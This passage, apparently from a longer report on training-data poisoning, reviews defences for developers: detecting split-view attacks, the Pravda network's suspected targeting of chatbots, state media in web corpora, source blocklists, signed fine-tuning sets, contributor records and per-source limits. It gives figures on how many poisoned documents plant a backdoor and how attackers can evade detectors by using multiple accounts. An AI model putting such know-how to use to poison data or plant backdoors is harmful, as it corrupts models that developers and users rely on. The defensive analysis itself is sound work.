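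Common Crawl often has several copies of the same page from different dates, so a developer could flag pages where new comments appeared between visits. But pages also change constantly for harmless reasons. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M with a copy they downloaded several months later, 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image, so a detector that flagged every change would have flagged almost three quarters of them.

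Combining records of image changes with records of domain ownership worked much better. To search for real split-view attacks, the team looked for domains where both had changed. In CC-3M, among domains with more than ten images, it found only one, whose new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, it examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. The search was designed for images, but a developer could adapt it to text by reading pages whose content changed completely after the domain was sold.

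Developers could also use older copies of pages to apply the delay proposed for Wikipedia to comments on other sites. They would accept a comment only if it was still there at a later crawl, which would give moderators time to delete it. This would help on sites with active moderators but not on abandoned blogs.

For web crawls, the official guidance recommends a different approach, trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. This makes an attack more work, but the sites may not be independent. One owner can run a hundred of them, and a simple count would then make that owner's claims look well supported. Deduplication also removes the repetition that the count relies on, so a developer would have to count sites before deduplicating and group them by owner where ownership is known.

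Another of its recommendations, adding clean data to outnumber the poison, has aged badly since Souly and colleagues published their experiments five months later.

### Attempts to seed training data

The confirmed cases of poisoning that NIST lists involve older kinds of systems. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave, and the company took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, so that it would misclassify genuine samples. All three systems kept learning from new submissions, so the attackers could soon see whether they had succeeded. Someone who plants text on the web may wait many months for a model trained on it.

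The best-known suspected attempt against language models is the Pravda network of about 150 websites. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, considers this intention almost certain in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It also found that the English site gives crawlers a complete map of its pages. This fits the suspected aim, though many ordinary websites do the same for search engines.

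Evidence that the network has changed a trained model is much weaker. Much of the early reporting confused training with retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while answering a question. A chatbot can repeat a page it retrieves without having been trained on it. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but the statement it quotes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, is about data that chatbots retrieve.

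NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, while 8% linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions on which reputable sources had published little. The study also criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they labelled it as disinformation. Since the chatbots in this study could search the web, the results don't show what the models had learned in training.

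DFRLab found that Common Crawl, a source of training data, held 37 pages from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If these pages passed rule-based filtering and deduplication at the Olmo 3 project's average rate, about 1,500 would remain. That is several times the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, but nobody knows how many pages it takes to change a model's answers about a war that thousands of other sources also cover. A developer could exclude all of these pages by blocking the domain.

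DFRLab couldn't test the effect of these pages. It needed a large model without chatbot training and chose Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. Instead, it gave the model the opening sentences of older propaganda and checked whether it could continue them:

- The model completed a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.
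- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It also reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media. Their text loads only when a browser runs a script, so Common Crawl had stored empty pages. But the model could recite a press release that the network had distributed in a simpler format.

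DFRLab suggests that Meta's filters may have kept the Doppelgänger pages out of the training data. That is possible, but models mostly recite text that appears there many times, so failure to recite a page is weak evidence that it was missing. Even a model that can finish an RT article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about the subject.

The best evidence of an effect on models comes from text that was probably not written for them. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined searches of open training data with pretraining experiments and tests of commercial chatbots. They found that state-coordinated media made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open web corpus. This is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia, according to the team's page *How much Chinese state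 coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* The researchers identified these documents by comparing five-word sequences in the corpus with those in known state media articles, which also let them recognise copies on other websites.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* also reports that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The paper describes this comparison as correlational, which is why the pretraining experiments matter. Most state media text isn't poison under the definition in the first chapter, because its writers were presumably trying to influence people rather than models, but it has much the same effect for a developer who wants an even-handed model.

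### Blocking known sources

Developers can exclude known propaganda sites by their addresses. The Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used lists of sites linked to Russian propaganda, including sites banned in the European Union. The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

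The team therefore gave up on judging sources and filtered by topic instead. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, surely including many honest ones, such as histories of medieval Novgorod and articles by Russian critics of the war.

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured how much such lists miss. Trained reviewers read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a common Russian propaganda narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the marked results, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. Language models that read the text did better, but the best reached an F1 of only 0.73, and smaller ones often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it. An origin list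 is an easy way to remove known sites, but it misses the same claims on other websites.

### Signed versions of a fine-tuning set

Provenance is much easier to establish for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. The developer commissions or selects the examples, so someone approves them at a definite point. A hash recorded then lets later users check that their copy matches the approved version.

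The NSA guidance adds digital signatures, which show that a particular person approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. Under the guidance, the developer signs the original dataset, and anyone who revises it signs the new version. A ledger records every change, and nobody can delete or rewrite its entries. Before each training run, the software checks the signatures. If a check fails, the developer stops and audits the whole database. The guidance applies this process to fine-tuning and to all later training that changes the model's weights.

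Such a system would catch an attacker who secretly alters an approved dataset before training, but not a contractor who writes poisoned examples and signs them himself. It would still show who supplied them. If a reviewer later finds one poisoned recipe with a link to the bakery, the developer can check everything else that contractor submitted.

### Records of contributors

A record of who wrote each example can also make a weak detector much stronger. The best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's test caught 39 of the 100 poisoned pairs but also flagged about 66, or 1.3%, of the clean ones, so most of its flags were false alarms. If all 100 poisoned pairs came from one account, the developer could count flags by account and find 39 for that one, compared with one or two on average for an honest contributor of 100 pairs. Honest people who write unusually would collect more, but probably not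 dozens.

The advantage disappears if the attacker uses 100 accounts and submits one pair from each. The developer then sees about 105 accounts with a single flag each, of which 39 belong to the attacker. The usefulness of contributor records depends on how well the developer can tell whether two accounts belong to the same person, which is easier with paid contractors than with anonymous users.

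An accurate record can also mislead. Furukawa and Oprea distinguish two ways of collecting examples from the public. In the first, people submit complete conversations, so an attacker writes both the prompt and the response. In the second, people use a chatbot whose operator saves the conversations for later training. The operator's own model writes every response, and a record would correctly list it as the author, but an attacker can still influence the responses by choosing the prompts. The record should therefore show who wrote the prompt as well as who wrote the response.

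### Limits on one source

A developer can limit how many examples each contributor supplies, even if a detector finds nothing wrong with them. How well this works depends on whether the attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the set.

The success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, so the limit per person has to be very low. Under the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single attacker limited to ten examples in a set of 50,000 would have a success rate of about 8%. With that limit, the developer would need at least 5,000 contributors to fill the set. An attacker with three accounts could supply 30 examples and reach about 76%.

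A looser limit on each supplier's share is enough against attacks that need a large share of the set, such as planting covert attitudes as in *Phantom Transfer*. If no supplier could provide more than 5% of the set, an attacker would have to control eight suppliers to reach the 40% used in one of that paper's tests.

Developers also need to decide what counts as one source. WildChat supplies 14% of the prompts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, but those prompts come from many different users. Guarding against both malicious dataset creators and malicious users takes two limits, one on the data taken from each dataset and one on the data taken from each user.

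### Responses written by other models

Language models now write many of the responses in fine-tuning sets. A useful record of each such response names the model, its version and the full instructions it received. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues show why the instructions matter. No reader could have found anything wrong with their German number lists, but someone who saw the instruction to answer only in German would have had an obvious reason to ask why it was there.

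Checking the instructions won't reveal a fault in the model that generated the data. The NSA guidance recommends tracking the data used for each model and asking suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, though this certification can't cover poison the supplier hasn't found.

A limit on human contributors also doesn't restrict how much of the data a single model writes. Olmo 3's developers replaced older responses with new ones from GPT-4.1, which is a sensible way to improve them but means that one model wrote a larger share of the data. If someone later discovers a backdoor in a model that generated training data, a record of which model wrote each response lets the developer find all of that model's responses and have another model rewrite them. Without that record, the developer would have to identify them from the text alone.
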